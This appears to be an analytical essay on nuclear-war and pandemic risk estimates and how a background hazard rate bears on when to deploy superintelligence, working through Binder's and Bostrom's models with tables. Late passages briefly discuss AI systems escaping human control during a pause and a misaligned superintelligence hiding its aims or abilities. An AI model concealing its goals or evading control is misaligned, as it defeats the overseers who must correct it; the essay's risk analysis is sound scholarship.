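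People also mix up such estimates when they repeat them. In its October post, Samotsvety wrote that Scoblic put the chance of a NATO–Russian nuclear exchange within a month at 5 percent. His 5 percent was for a conventional war within a year, and he put the chance of a nuclear exchange within a month at 0.1 percent.

In *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* (2022), users of the forecasting platform Metaculus put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning that year at 0.35 percent, as of 24 March. They judged this similar to the annual risk during the Cold War. Lundgren had put that risk at between 1.3 and 2.1 percent, but for nuclear wars of any size.

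### Forecasts that nobody can check

Kwong, Bartoux and Acton (2025) point out in *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study, that there have been too few cases of nuclear use and near misses for nuclear forecasters to learn how accurate they are.

Three workshops in 2024, on North Korea, Russia and China, brought together 36 people, including nuclear experts, regional specialists and skilled forecasters. At each workshop, participants considered four imaginary crises set in 2029 that began with 25 deaths, and estimated the chance that each would escalate from one level to the next. The levels were 100 more deaths, a nuclear alert by the adversary, nuclear use by the adversary in the region, nuclear use by the United States and finally a nuclear attack on a US state. For one crisis involving China, estimates of the chance of reaching the last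 level differed by twenty orders of magnitude.

When an estimate multiplies the probabilities of several steps, moderate disagreements about each step become a very large disagreement about the result. If one person gives each of five steps a 10 percent chance and another gives each 1 percent, their results are one in 100,000 and one in 10 billion. Kwong and colleagues think that a gap of that size reflects a real disagreement, but that there is probably no meaningful difference between one in 10 billion and something even smaller.

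Expertise made no difference to the estimates. In about two-thirds of cases, participants' estimates implied that a nuclear war was most likely to stop after the adversary's first use and least likely to reach an attack on a US state. These estimates are closer to Samotsvety's view of escalation than to Scoblic's, but they are opinions about something that has never happened.

Kwong and colleagues still favour forecasting, because they think the disagreement arises from how poorly escalation is understood, and numerical estimates make that disagreement visible. They ask forecasters to publish their uncertainty and to round their estimates to one significant figure, or perhaps to the nearest power of ten. By that standard, Rodriguez's 0.38 percent and Scoblic's 0.65 percent are hard to tell apart.

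Reaching 2045 without a nuclear catastrophe would barely help settle the disagreement, because it would favour the superforecasters' 1 percent estimate over the experts' 5 percent by odds of only 1.04 to 1. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for forecasters' skill comes mostly from questions about the next one to six months. As a partial substitute, they scored participants on how well they predicted the median expert's answers. This tests how well someone understands expert opinion, but the experts could all be wrong in the same direction.

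### From a large war to extinction

Blast, fire and radioactive fallout could kill tens or hundreds of millions of people, but the main threat to people far from the targets would be nuclear winter. Burning cities would produce soot, and if enough of it rose into the stratosphere, above the rain that would wash it out, it could block sunlight for years. Temperatures would then fall, harvests would fail, and people would starve in countries that no weapon had hit.

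Researchers disagree about how much would burn in a nuclear war and how high the soot would rise. A group including the climate scientists Alan Robock and Brian Toon estimated in 2022 that famine could kill more than 2 billion people after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. In 2018 a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory modelled an exchange of 100 weapons between India and Pakistan and found that most of the soot would stay too low to cool the climate much. Robock, Toon and others replied that the team had modelled an area with too little to burn, but the team stood by its result.

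A 2025 National Academies report on the environmental effects of nuclear war traced the chain from explosions to fires, smoke, climate, crops and society, and found large uncertainties along the way. As in the escalation estimates, the uncertainties in each step multiply. The result also depends on choices that climate models cannot predict, such as whether commanders target cities or missile silos in open country, and whether governments keep trading food.

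Even 5 billion deaths would leave about 3 billion people alive, and the cooling would do less damage in parts of the southern hemisphere. Scouras therefore considers nuclear war a global catastrophic risk but not an existential one, and calls claims to the contrary careless. He is probably right about immediate extinction. But a permanent collapse would also be an existential catastrophe, so whether nuclear war is an existential risk depends on whether the survivors could rebuild.

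There are good reasons to expect that survivors could rebuild. Fewer than a billion people were alive when industrialisation began, and survivors would have books, tools and scrap metal that their ancestors lacked. But people have already used up much of the most accessible coal and oil, and the survivors might fight again with the remaining weapons. A weakened world might also be less able to withstand a pandemic or some other disaster. No society has recovered from a collapse of the whole world economy, so the odds are hard to estimate from history.

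The surveys give some idea of how much less likely extinction is than a very large war. In the 2022 tournament, experts put the chance that nuclear weapons would cause extinction at about one-fifteenth of the chance that they would kill a tenth of humanity. Superforecasters put it at about one fifty-fourth. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at about one in 1,000 over the next century, or about 0.001 percent a year. This is the same as the superforecasters' figure for extinction, although Ord's estimate also covers permanent collapse.

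Scientific American's *Why game theory could be critical in a nuclear war* reports a March 2026 lecture in which the physicist David Gross estimated that the annual risk of nuclear war was rising from 1 percent to about 2 percent. He concluded that the "half-life of humanity" was about 35 years. A 2 percent annual risk gives that half-life only if every nuclear war causes extinction. If one in 35 did, as the 2008 survey suggests for wars that kill at least a million people, the half-life would be about 1,200 years. The right risk figure for a model of when to deploy superintelligence likewise depends on whether the model counts deaths among people now alive or the loss of humanity's future.

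### Whether a Cold War rate fits 2026

Most estimates based on the historical record describe a confrontation between two superpowers. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, according to the Carnegie Corporation, an American foundation, and they hold about 12,200 warheads, down from a peak of some 70,000. The smaller arsenals limit the damage the worst possible war could do, but they don't show that war has become less likely, because a false alarm or a crisis can lead to a launch whether a country has 4,000 warheads or 30,000.

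The Cold War record is least useful for pairs of countries that had few or no nuclear crises with each other before 1991, such as India and Pakistan or the United States and North Korea. According to the experts surveyed in 2024, such pairs now account for much of the danger. Those experts also estimated how much particular events before 2030 would change the risk of a catastrophe by 2045:

| Event before 2030 | Median expert's chance of the event | Effect on the risk of catastrophe |
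|---|---|---|
| 500 deaths in fighting between Russia and the United States | 5% | 3.1 times |
| 500 deaths in fighting between Russia and another NATO country | 10% | 3 times |
| China invades Taiwan | 25% | 2.3 times |
| Iran acquires nuclear weapons | 25% | 1.5 times |
| 500 deaths in fighting between India and Pakistan | 20% | 1.4 times |
| A nuclear weapon explodes by accident | 1% | No change |

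These answers are a reason to doubt that a constant rate fits any long period. They show what experts would infer from each event, which may differ from what the event would cause. The clearest example is an accidental explosion. About 15 percent of participants would have lowered their forecast after one, some because they thought it would shock governments into reducing the danger.

Arms control between the United States and Russia has weakened further since that survey. New START, the last treaty limiting their long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, leaving them without a bilateral limit on such weapons for the first time in decades. Lewis and Stein (2026) noted this in *(Just Like) New START is Over* and mentioned reports of an informal deal to avoid drastic steps for six months. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear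 Disarmament?* (2026), President Trump turned down President Putin's offer to keep observing the treaty's main limits, and by December no negotiations were under way with either Russia or China.

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association calls this useful but insufficient, because the same three countries, with Britain and France, issued a stronger statement in 2022 and have held regular nuclear talks since 2010. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the leaders set no timetable and left the wars in Ukraine and Iran out of their declaration. The 2024 forecasters would probably not have changed their estimates much, because the median participant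 said that summits between adversaries would make no difference.

The added risk from losing New START is harder to estimate. Scoblic argues that such treaties make a panicked decision less likely by giving each side a clearer view of the other's forces. Scouras cautions that analysts often don't know whether a measure such as cutting arsenals would raise or lower the overall risk. A new arms race would take years to change the size of a war, while leaders already have as few minutes to decide as they did in the 1980s.

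The Belfer Center seminar *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* presented the 2024 survey's medians again in October 2025. The participants had answered before India and Pakistan exchanged missile strikes in May 2025 and before New START expired. Forecasts for 2026 should probably be higher, but the participants' answers suggest only a modest increase. Even 500 deaths in fighting between India and Pakistan would have raised the median expert's estimate of the annual risk only from about 0.25 to 0.35 percent, still well below Lundgren's Cold War average of 1.3 percent.

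## A model of when to deploy superintelligence

An annual risk of catastrophe is a reason to hurry only if waiting brings too little in return. What waiting can bring is time to make superintelligence safer. In 2021 Binder published a model on the EA Forum for weighing one against the other, which Bostrom calls minimalist. It has three assumptions:

- Until superintelligence arrives, humanity faces a constant background extinction rate, h, from all other dangers.
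- People can deploy a superintelligence at any time, T. With probability p(T) its aims conflict with human survival and humanity goes extinct. Otherwise it removes all further danger.
- The only goal is to maximise the chance of reaching that safe future.

### Deriving the rule

Humanity survives until time T with probability exp(−hT), and deployment then succeeds with probability 1 − p(T). The chance of a safe future is therefore

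W(T) = exp(−hT) × (1 − p(T)).

Waiting lowers the chance of surviving until deployment. If safety work is making progress, it also raises the chance that deployment succeeds. Differentiating shows which effect is larger:

dW/dT = exp(−hT) × [−p′(T) − h(1 − p(T))].

Here p′(T) is the rate at which the deployment risk changes, so −p′(T) is positive while AI is getting safer. The exponential is always positive, so waiting helps whenever the bracket is positive, which means

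−p′(T) / (1 − p(T)) > h.

The left-hand side is the yearly growth in the chance of success, as a proportion of that chance. People should wait while safety work keeps this rate above h, and deploy when it falls to h.

In Bostrom's summary of the rule, that the "proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard", safety improvement means the proportional rise in the chance of success. It is easy to misread as the proportional fall in the risk of failure. If that risk fell by 10 percent every year, someone who compared the 10 percent with a background hazard of 1 percent a year would wait for ever. But once the risk of failure is 0.1 percent, cutting it by a tenth adds only 0.01 percentage points to the chance of success, which is far less than the background hazard.

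However safety work goes, there is a limit to how long waiting can be worthwhile. Waiting until T gives at most an exp(−hT) chance of success, even if AI has become perfectly safe by then. If deploying today has an 80 percent chance of success and h is 1 percent, waiting longer than 22 years can't be worthwhile. If h is 0.1 percent, the limit is 223 years. Binder adds that if h never falls below some positive level, deploying eventually is better than never deploying, however dangerous the AI is, because extinction is otherwise certain in the end.

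### The acceptable risk

To get a number, Binder assumes that the deployment risk falls exponentially at a rate r, from p₀ today to p₀ × exp(−rT). Then −p′ equals rp, and the condition for deploying becomes rp / (1 − p) = h. Solving for p gives

p = h / (h + r).

In the model, it is best to deploy at once if today's risk is below this threshold. If the risk is above it, the best wait is (1/r) × ln(p₀(h + r)/h) years.

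Suppose the risk of deploying today is 20 percent and r is 10 percent a year.

| Background rate, h | Risk to accept | Wait | Chance of a safe future |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 9.1% | 8 years | 84.0% |
| 0.1% a year | 1.0% | 30 years | 96.1% |
| 0.011% a year | 0.11% | 52 years | 99.3% |

Deploying today would give an 80 percent chance of success in every row. When h is 1 percent, the first year of waiting raises that chance to 81.9 percent, a proportional gain of 2.4 percent, against a loss of about 1 percent from that year's risk of catastrophe. By the ninth year the gain has shrunk to 0.94 percent, which is less than the loss.

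The acceptable risk is nearly proportional to h when h is small, but the wait changes more slowly, growing by about 23 years for each tenfold cut in h.

Overestimating and underestimating h both lower the chance of a safe future. Someone who plans for 1 percent when the true rate is 0.011 percent deploys after eight years and has a 90.8 percent chance of a safe future, instead of the possible 99.3 percent. Someone who plans for 0.011 percent when the true rate is 1 percent waits 52 years and has a 59 percent chance instead of 84 percent. A planner who thinks the two rates equally likely should wait about 15 years and accept a 4.5 percent risk from AI, close to what the average of the two rates implies. As with the estimates of war, the mean matters more than the median. Even a one in 100 chance that the true rate is 1 percent would add about 0.01 percentage points to the mean annual rate,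 almost doubling an estimate of 0.011 percent.

### Why the rate of nuclear war is not h

The table's top row uses Hellman's estimate for nuclear war, as if every nuclear war were the end of humanity. The middle row uses Binder's own illustrative rate, and the bottom row uses the 2008 survey's rate for extinction through nuclear war. To get from a rate of war to nuclear war's contribution to h, one has to multiply twice:

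contribution to h = annual rate of nuclear war × share of wars that are existential catastrophes × share of that risk that AI would remove.

If the rate of nuclear war is 1 percent a year, one war in 35 is existential, and AI would remove half of the danger, then nuclear war contributes 0.014 percent a year. The acceptable deployment risk is then 0.14 percent, and the wait before deployment is 49 years. Using the full 1 percent in the formula would mean accepting more than sixty times as much deployment risk.

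The last factor appears because Binder assumes that a successful deployment ends all danger. Suppose instead that a hazard h₁ remains afterward. Over a long fixed period of N years, the chance of survival is then exp(−hT) × (1 − p) × exp(−h₁(N − T)). Apart from a constant, the two exponentials combine into exp(−(h − h₁)T), so the hazards affect the timing only through their difference. A danger that AI can't remove is the same whether people deploy early or late, so it gives them no reason to hurry. If advanced AI made nuclear war more likely, the difference for that hazard would be negative, and nuclear risk would be a reason to delay.

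Forecasters disagree more about the share of wars that are existential than about the chance of a very large war. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*, which covers its 2022 forecasting tournament, suggests that experts and superforecasters may have disagreed more about nuclear winter than about conflict. Better evidence on close calls would do little to resolve a disagreement about nuclear winter.

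Wars that humanity survives still affect when to deploy superintelligence, because they can change p. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, lists war among the things that could make AI more dangerous. McAleese also argues that delay tends to reduce total risk when the risk from AI is high compared with all other existential risk. Binder's rule is more exact, because it treats a high deployment risk as a reason to wait only if waiting lowers that risk.

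Binder concluded that a deployment risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. At Binder's rate of 0.1 percent, a deployment threshold of 3 percent requires safety progress of about 3 percent a year. At 0.011 percent, it requires progress of only about a third of a percent a year, which would mean safety research was hardly working.

### Other hazards

Besides nuclear war, h should probably include engineered pandemics, since a superintelligence might help detect and stop them. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* compares the tournament's forecasts of extinction from disease with older estimates. The table below adds the nuclear estimates from the same sources, on the assumption that AI would remove both dangers completely.

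| Source | Nuclear war, whole period | Disease, whole period | Both, per year | Risk to accept | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.074% | 0.012% | 0.0011% | 0.01% | 75 years |
| Specialists in each field, 2022 | 0.55% | 1.01% | 0.020% | 0.20% | 46 years |
| 2008 survey | 1% | 2.05% | 0.033% | 0.33% | 41 years |
| Ord, *The Precipice* | 0.1% | 3.3% | 0.035% | 0.34% | 41 years |

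The estimates run to 2100, except Ord's, which covers a century and includes permanent collapse. Disease accounts for about two-thirds or more of the combined rate in every estimate except the superforecasters', so anyone arguing for haste from existential risk should probably talk more about pandemics than about nuclear war. The specialists' figure is fragile because only seven biorisk experts answered the final survey.

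An estimate of total extinction risk can't be used directly for h, because the model already counts the danger of deploying superintelligence in p. The median expert estimate in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* is a 6 percent chance of human extinction by 2100, which includes extinction caused by AI. Basing h on the whole 6 percent would count that danger twice and raise the acceptable risk to about 0.8 percent, four times the specialists' figure.

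### Whose survival counts

Binder's h is an annual rate for all of humanity, but governments usually care most about their own country. A government that fears nuclear attack counts every war that would destroy it, even if people survive elsewhere. If it puts that danger at 1 percent a year, it will deploy superintelligence at a 9.1 percent risk, which everyone else bears too. If the rate for humanity is 0.011 percent a year, the government's choice lowers the chance of a safe future from 99.3 to 90.8 percent.

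Binder concludes from this that publishing a safety technique could increase existential risk if it lowers the deployment risk enough for a selfish government to deploy, but not enough for deployment to be best for humanity. This doesn't follow if safety improves steadily. The government would then deploy even without the technique once the risk fell to 9.1 percent, so the technique can only lower the risk at which it deploys.

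A partial safety advance can lead a government to deploy at a higher risk if progress comes in jumps. Suppose the risk of deploying is 12 percent and researchers expect a breakthrough in two years that will cut it to 1 percent. A government facing a 1 percent annual risk of catastrophe would wait, since the chance of success would rise by an eighth and the risk of catastrophe during the wait would be only about 2 percent. If someone now publishes a partial fix that cuts the deployment risk to 2 percent, waiting would raise the chance of success by only about 1 percent. The government would then deploy at once, at twice the risk it would have faced after the breakthrough. Sharing the technique could also do harm if other countries would have used the extra time to restrain the government.

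A race greatly raises the selfish threshold. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes two states that each weigh the prize for deploying first against a chance of catastrophe that falls with time spent on safety research. In Binder's formula, a government that considered a rival's victory as bad as its own destruction would add the chance of that victory to h. If it thought the rival had a 10 percent chance of winning each year, it would accept a deployment risk of at least 50 percent.

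h is also much higher for individuals than for humanity. Bostrom's appendix derives the launch date that maximises the remaining life-years of people now alive. The acceptable risk is (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r), where m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch and m₁ is the rate after a successful launch. If m₁ is zero, this is Binder's formula with the death rate in place of the extinction rate. Bostrom sets m₀ at 2.5 percent and m₁ at 0.07 percent, so with r at 10 percent the acceptable risk is 19.4 percent. From a starting risk of 20 percent, the best wait is under four months, compared with 52 years for humanity's survival with h at 0.011 percent.

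### If the background rate changes

Assuming a constant h can mislead someone deciding in the middle of a crisis, because a dangerous period justifies early deployment only if people expect it to last. Suppose existential risk is 5 percent a year for two years and 0.011 percent a year after that. At 5 percent the formula's threshold is 33 percent, so a leader who looked only at the present danger would deploy at once and have an 80 percent chance of a safe future. Waiting through those two years and another fifty would raise that chance to about 90 percent. Binder acknowledges that the rule is only local and that the chance of a safe future can start rising again after a long enough wait.

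The background rate may also fall without superintelligence. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that when dangerous technology already exists, further development can lower risk by producing protective technology sooner and by making societies rich enough to spend more on safety. They conclude that faster growth is often safer. In Binder's model, the same process would make waiting for superintelligence less dangerous, provided that other technology kept advancing.

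AI development itself may push the rate up. Bostrom thinks that if the death rate changes sharply around the time AI reaches human level, it is more likely to rise than fall, because such systems could enable more people to make biological weapons or could help trigger a major war. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3 percent, or 1.5 percent if language models reached certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems.

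A later experiment slightly lowered such estimates. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed forecasters about a trial in which 153 novices tried three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. About 5 percent of those with access to language models completed all three, compared with about 7 percent of those with only the internet. After seeing these results, the forecasters lowered their median probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. They said it would be 0.7 percent if a new trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed.

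The trial tested only novices, and its models, from mid-2025, are now well behind the best. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) cites a RAND study from December 2025 that found AI models could guide users through technical steps in making biological weapons. If AI multiplied the specialists' estimate of the yearly risk of extinction through disease by five, as the experts expected for smaller epidemics, the specialists' combined h would rise from 0.020 to 0.072 percent. The acceptable deployment risk would rise from 0.2 to 0.7 percent, and the wait would fall from 46 to 33 years.

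Whether this is a reason to hurry depends on when people pause AI development. If they pause once AI can already help make weapons, they face the higher h for as long as they wait. If they pause earlier, or keep dangerous abilities out of most people's hands, they avoid much of the rise.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) also counts the danger that existing AI systems will escape human control while people wait. The scenario follows the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a group that has proposed ways to pace AI development. It covers 18 months in which AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly everything, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. Even just operating the AI available at the start carries a risk of 0.235 percent a month, or about 2.8 percent a year, which is some 250 times the 2008 survey's rate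 for extinction through nuclear war. On these pessimistic assumptions, nuclear war hardly affects the timing.

### How fast safety improves

The acceptable risk depends on r as much as on h, and Gan points out that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the danger. In Gan's scenario, a lab's usual safety work cuts the danger by about 8 percent a month, roughly ten times Binder's rate. If p fell that fast, the 52-year wait would be about seven years. If p fell by only 1 percent a year, the wait would be about 290 years and the acceptable risk 1.1 percent.

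With a deployment risk of 20 percent today, waiting is worthwhile only if r is more than four times h. If h is 1 percent, progress of 3 percent a year is too slow to justify any delay, but if h is 0.011 percent, progress of 0.05 percent a year is enough.

Safety progress is unlikely to be steady. Bostrom expects a burst of progress once researchers can study a system that is ready to deploy. It might last weeks or months, followed by about a year of fairly fast progress, several years of moderate progress and then very little. This favours pausing once such a system exists. Gan compared start dates for a one-year pause within the 18-month scenario and found that pausing at the beginning was best, or nearly so, in most cases. Waiting until the ninth month was clearly better only if the productivity of safety research tripled as AI improved and half of the early findings no longer applied to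 later systems.

A delay can also make p rise. Bostrom warns that a badly run pause might move development to less careful companies or countries. Computing power could also keep growing during the pause, so that AI advances in a sudden, riskier leap afterwards. In Binder's model, waiting while p is rising makes sense only if people expect p to fall later.

### Futures of different quality

Binder treats all safe futures as equally good and a failed deployment as exactly as bad as extinction from any other cause. But a failure could be worse than extinction, for example if it created suffering on a vast scale. If a failure were as much worse than extinction as a safe future is better than it, the acceptable risk would halve. A failure could also be less bad than extinction because, as Bostrom notes, a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone. If a failure kept half the value of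 a safe future, the acceptable risk would double.

Delay may also improve the future after success by giving governments time to decide who will control superintelligence and how to share its benefits. If the value of a safe future grows by some percentage each year, that percentage adds to the growth in the chance of success, and people should wait as long as their sum exceeds h. If h is 0.011 percent, a year of preparation that made the future 0.02 percent better would justify waiting even if AI had stopped getting safer.

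## Background risk as an argument for faster AI

How much nuclear war matters to an argument for faster AI depends largely on whether the concern is the loss of humanity's future or the deaths of people now alive.

### Nuclear war as the whole reason

The most direct argument for faster AI is that humanity has no other reliable way to end the risk of nuclear war. A financial collapse or a border dispute cannot end civilisation by itself, but either can lead to a war that escalates between nuclear powers. Trade and better government seemed to be lowering the danger from the late 1980s to the mid-2010s, until Russia and China moved back towards one-man rule. If the danger never falls to zero, a nuclear war will happen eventually. A superintelligence might find settlements that human negotiators would miss, and it would have no nation of its own to favour. People who accept this argument conclude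 that the world should build one as soon as it can.

Proponents of this argument say that even if a nuclear war left survivors, the surviving states would probably be militarised and prepared to fight again, and one of them would eventually develop advanced AI for use in war. On this view, today's societies are better placed to build it than any later ones will be.

Supporters of this argument cite the alarms of 1983 but don't derive an annual rate of nuclear war from them. Suppose that a major nuclear war happens once every 150 years on average, or 0.67 percent a year, and that every such war permanently ruins humanity's prospects. If safety work cuts the risk of deploying superintelligence by 10 percent a year, the acceptable risk is 6.3 percent under Binder's rule from *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*. If the risk today is 20 percent, the best wait is nearly twelve years. Building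 superintelligence immediately would make sense only if safety work reduced the risk by less than about 2.7 percent a year. So even if every major nuclear war would ruin humanity's prospects, the case for rushing requires a pessimistic view of safety research.

Some supporters of faster AI add an argument from astronomy. They reason that if AI often destroyed the species that built it, the AI would survive and spread through space, and we see no sign of that. Nuclear war would instead leave the silence we observe. But a civilisation expanding at close to the speed of light would be nearly invisible until it arrived, and the silence could also mean that intelligent life is rare.

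### The comparison with Ord's figures

McAleese makes the same comparison with numbers and finds that nuclear war is no reason to speed up AI. The background risk figures all come from Ord's *The Precipice*, and McAleese cites no close calls.

| Danger | Chance of existential catastrophe in a century | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural hazards | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
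| Natural pandemics | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| Climate change | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| Other environmental damage | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 0.03% |
| Unforeseen dangers from human activity | 3.3% | 0.03% |
| Other dangers from human activity | 2% | 0.02% |

The first five rows are state risks and add up to about 0.003 percent a year. McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of AI safety research lowers that chance by about one percentage point. A year's delay would therefore remove about 300 times as much risk as it added. McAleese writes that if state risks were the only other danger, humanity could wait 1,000 years without accumulating much risk. The total over that time would be about 3 percent.

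The case for speed in McAleese's paper depends on the last three rows. Only a few governments have nuclear weapons, but future biotechnology might let almost anyone cause a catastrophe. If superintelligence came before those later dangers, it could help humanity through them. Otherwise humanity would have to survive each of them unaided and then face the danger from AI as well. Together the three rows add up to a risk of about 8 percent a century, close to the 10 percent Ord gives for AI.

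Spread evenly, though, a risk of 8 percent a century is less than 0.1 percentage points a year, under a tenth of the one-point reduction McAleese expects from a year of safety research. These figures support faster AI only if the new dangers arrive in the next few years or safety research is much less productive than that. If McAleese's guess is ten times too high, the gain from waiting roughly equals the added danger from new technology. The risk from nuclear war would still be a hundred times too small to affect the decision.

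McAleese also questions whether speed is the best way to change the order in which technologies arrive. Governments could slow the most dangerous technologies and put more money into protective ones, a policy called differential technological development. This would preserve the time for safety research, but it requires cooperation between countries that a war, or even a sharp rise in tension, could make impossible.

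### Moving faster through a dangerous period

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue for speeding up technology in general. If the yearly risk depends on how advanced technology is, a world that spends twenty years at a level with a 0.1 percent yearly risk accumulates a risk of about 2 percent. Developing twice as fast would cut that to ten years and about 1 percent. Faster growth also makes people richer, and richer people gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose by dying, so they are willing to spend more on safety. Bostrom summarises Aschenbrenner's original 2020 version as the claim that we live in a "time of perils", able to build doomsday technologies but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection.

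The argument applies at any yearly rate of catastrophe, so it doesn't depend on a count of close calls, but the size of the benefit depends on the rate. At Ord's estimated rate for nuclear war, getting through the dangerous period ten years sooner would avoid about a 0.01 percent chance of existential catastrophe.

The halving also applies only to state risk. Deploying a new system sooner doesn't reduce its transition risk, and may increase it if people have less time to prepare. For someone who thinks superintelligence is the largest danger ahead, the argument is a reason to speed up vaccines, sensors and economic growth, but it gives little reason to speed up AI itself.

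### Ordinary deaths in Bostrom's paper

Bostrom's thresholds are much higher because he counts only the life-years of people now alive. His first model compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. Without it, he assumes, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly the global life expectancy of 73 minus the median age of a little over 30. With it, medicine would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07 percent of such people die each year, and at that constant rate the average remaining life would be 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years. If launching has a chance x of killing everyone at once, it raises average life expectancy when

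(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 33 percent.

The 97 percent threshold applies when the only choice is between launching now and never launching, and it falls if people can also wait. If safety work cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, the best time to launch in Bostrom's model is immediately when the initial risk is 5 percent, after 9.4 years when it is 50 percent and after 13.8 years when it is 80 percent. The wait is shorter if progress is very fast, because the risk soon becomes small, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. Bostrom summarizes his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly until they have a system ready to deploy and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it.

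These calculations include no estimate of the risk of nuclear war. The yearly death rate before launch, 2.5 percent, is one divided by 40. In one variant Bostrom doubles it to 5 percent, to represent a world that grows more dangerous as AI approaches human level, and finds that the best pauses become only modestly shorter. He leaves an analysis in terms of existential risk for later work, which he warns in a preface to the online version "might never get done". In the discussion below that version, a commenter who appears to be Bostrom lists a big nuclear war, without giving a rate for it, among the dangers that accumulate during a delay. The commenter adds that such a war would be devastating for people now alive even if humanity eventually recovered.

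An annual death rate of 2.5 percent is too high for judging a short delay. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.76 percent of the world's population. The average person may well have 40 years left, but most people are young or middle-aged and will die decades from now, so a year's delay would mean about a third as many deaths as a constant 2.5 percent implies. Bostrom's timing formula depends on the death rate around the time of launch, which is closer to 0.76 percent for a launch in the next few years.

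Adding nuclear war to both death rates shows how much it could matter. If a war would kill 5 billion people, as Robock, Toon and others estimate for a war between the United States and Russia, and superintelligence would remove the danger completely, then Hellman's estimate of a 1 percent annual risk of war adds 0.61 percentage points to the yearly death rate. The nuclear experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament put the risk of a war that kills at least a tenth of humanity at 0.11 percent a year, which adds 0.07 points. The table shows the highest launch risk worth accepting if safety work cuts that risk by 10 percent a year. Bostrom's formula treats such a cut as a continuous rate of 10.5 percent. At a continuous rate of 10 percent, the first threshold would be 19.4 percent.

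| Yearly death rate from other causes | Without nuclear war | With the 2022 experts' rate | With Hellman's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5%, Bostrom's assumption | 18.6% | 19.0% | 22.3% |
| 0.76%, deaths today | 6.1% | 6.6% | 10.9% |

Correcting the death rate changes the answer more than adding either nuclear estimate. If the starting risk is 20 percent, the correction lengthens the best wait from about eight months to about eleven years. On Hellman's figure, nuclear war would be nearly as deadly on average as all other causes of death combined, and including it would cut the eleven-year wait to a little under six years. Nuclear risk is therefore a real reason to hurry for someone who cares mainly about people now alive and accepts Hellman's figure, but only a slight one on the experts' figure.

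### Lives saved against lives risked

Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, also counts people now alive. His case for speed rests on faster medical progress and economic growth, and he gives no figure for nuclear risk. He thinks nobody can predict a policy's effects over billions of years, since experts disagree about the effects of a housing policy over twenty years. He also argues that an AI that destroyed humanity, unlike an asteroid, could build a civilisation of its own. He therefore counts the loss as eight billion lives, an enormous disaster but one that people can weigh against the lives AI might save.

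Barnett would accept a year's delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points. He would reject a decade's delay that cut it by one point, because he estimates that nearly a billion people whom AI might have saved would die in the meantime. At today's death rate the figure is closer to 620 million, but his conclusion still holds, since one point of extinction risk is equivalent to about 82 million deaths. A delay breaks even if it reduces the risk by about 0.76 percentage points a year. McAleese's guess of one point a year is slightly above that, so two people who shared the same values could reach opposite conclusions if they disagreed slightly about how quickly safety research reduces the risk.

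Barnett thinks the true gain from delay is far below that line. He argues that aircraft, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely, found the faults and fixed them, and that a pause would interrupt this process for AI. The comparison is weak because investigators can study an air crash, but no one would be left to study an AI failure that killed everyone. Barnett considers such a failure very unlikely, partly because he sees no evidence that today's models only pretend to behave well. One reader objected that if society becomes safer by adapting to a technology, a faster rollout gives it less time to adapt.

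In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström doubts that AI systems' good behaviour so far is much reassurance. He argues that a misaligned superintelligence might well understand its situation and hide its aims or abilities, and he cites research, some of it by Anthropic, suggesting that present systems are beginning to show this kind of awareness. He is criticising Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whose 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* he reads as another argument for pressing ahead, but his doubt also applies to Barnett's evidence.

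### Replies to Bostrom

Häggström's main complaint about Bostrom's paper is that it leaves out most of what people want. It considers only the length and quality of people's lives, not their wish for humanity to continue or their concern for people not yet born. It also never mentions consent. Häggström would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone took such a gamble, and the thought of policymakers relying on the paper frightens him.

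In reply to similar criticism, Bostrom said he would not defend this way of valuing outcomes as the correct one. He regards it as one part of a more complicated morality, which philosophers can study by working out what each part implies. That approach is reasonable, but critics noticed that some of the paper's most quotable lines omit the condition that only living people count. For example, the paper calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" for superintelligence without stating that condition.

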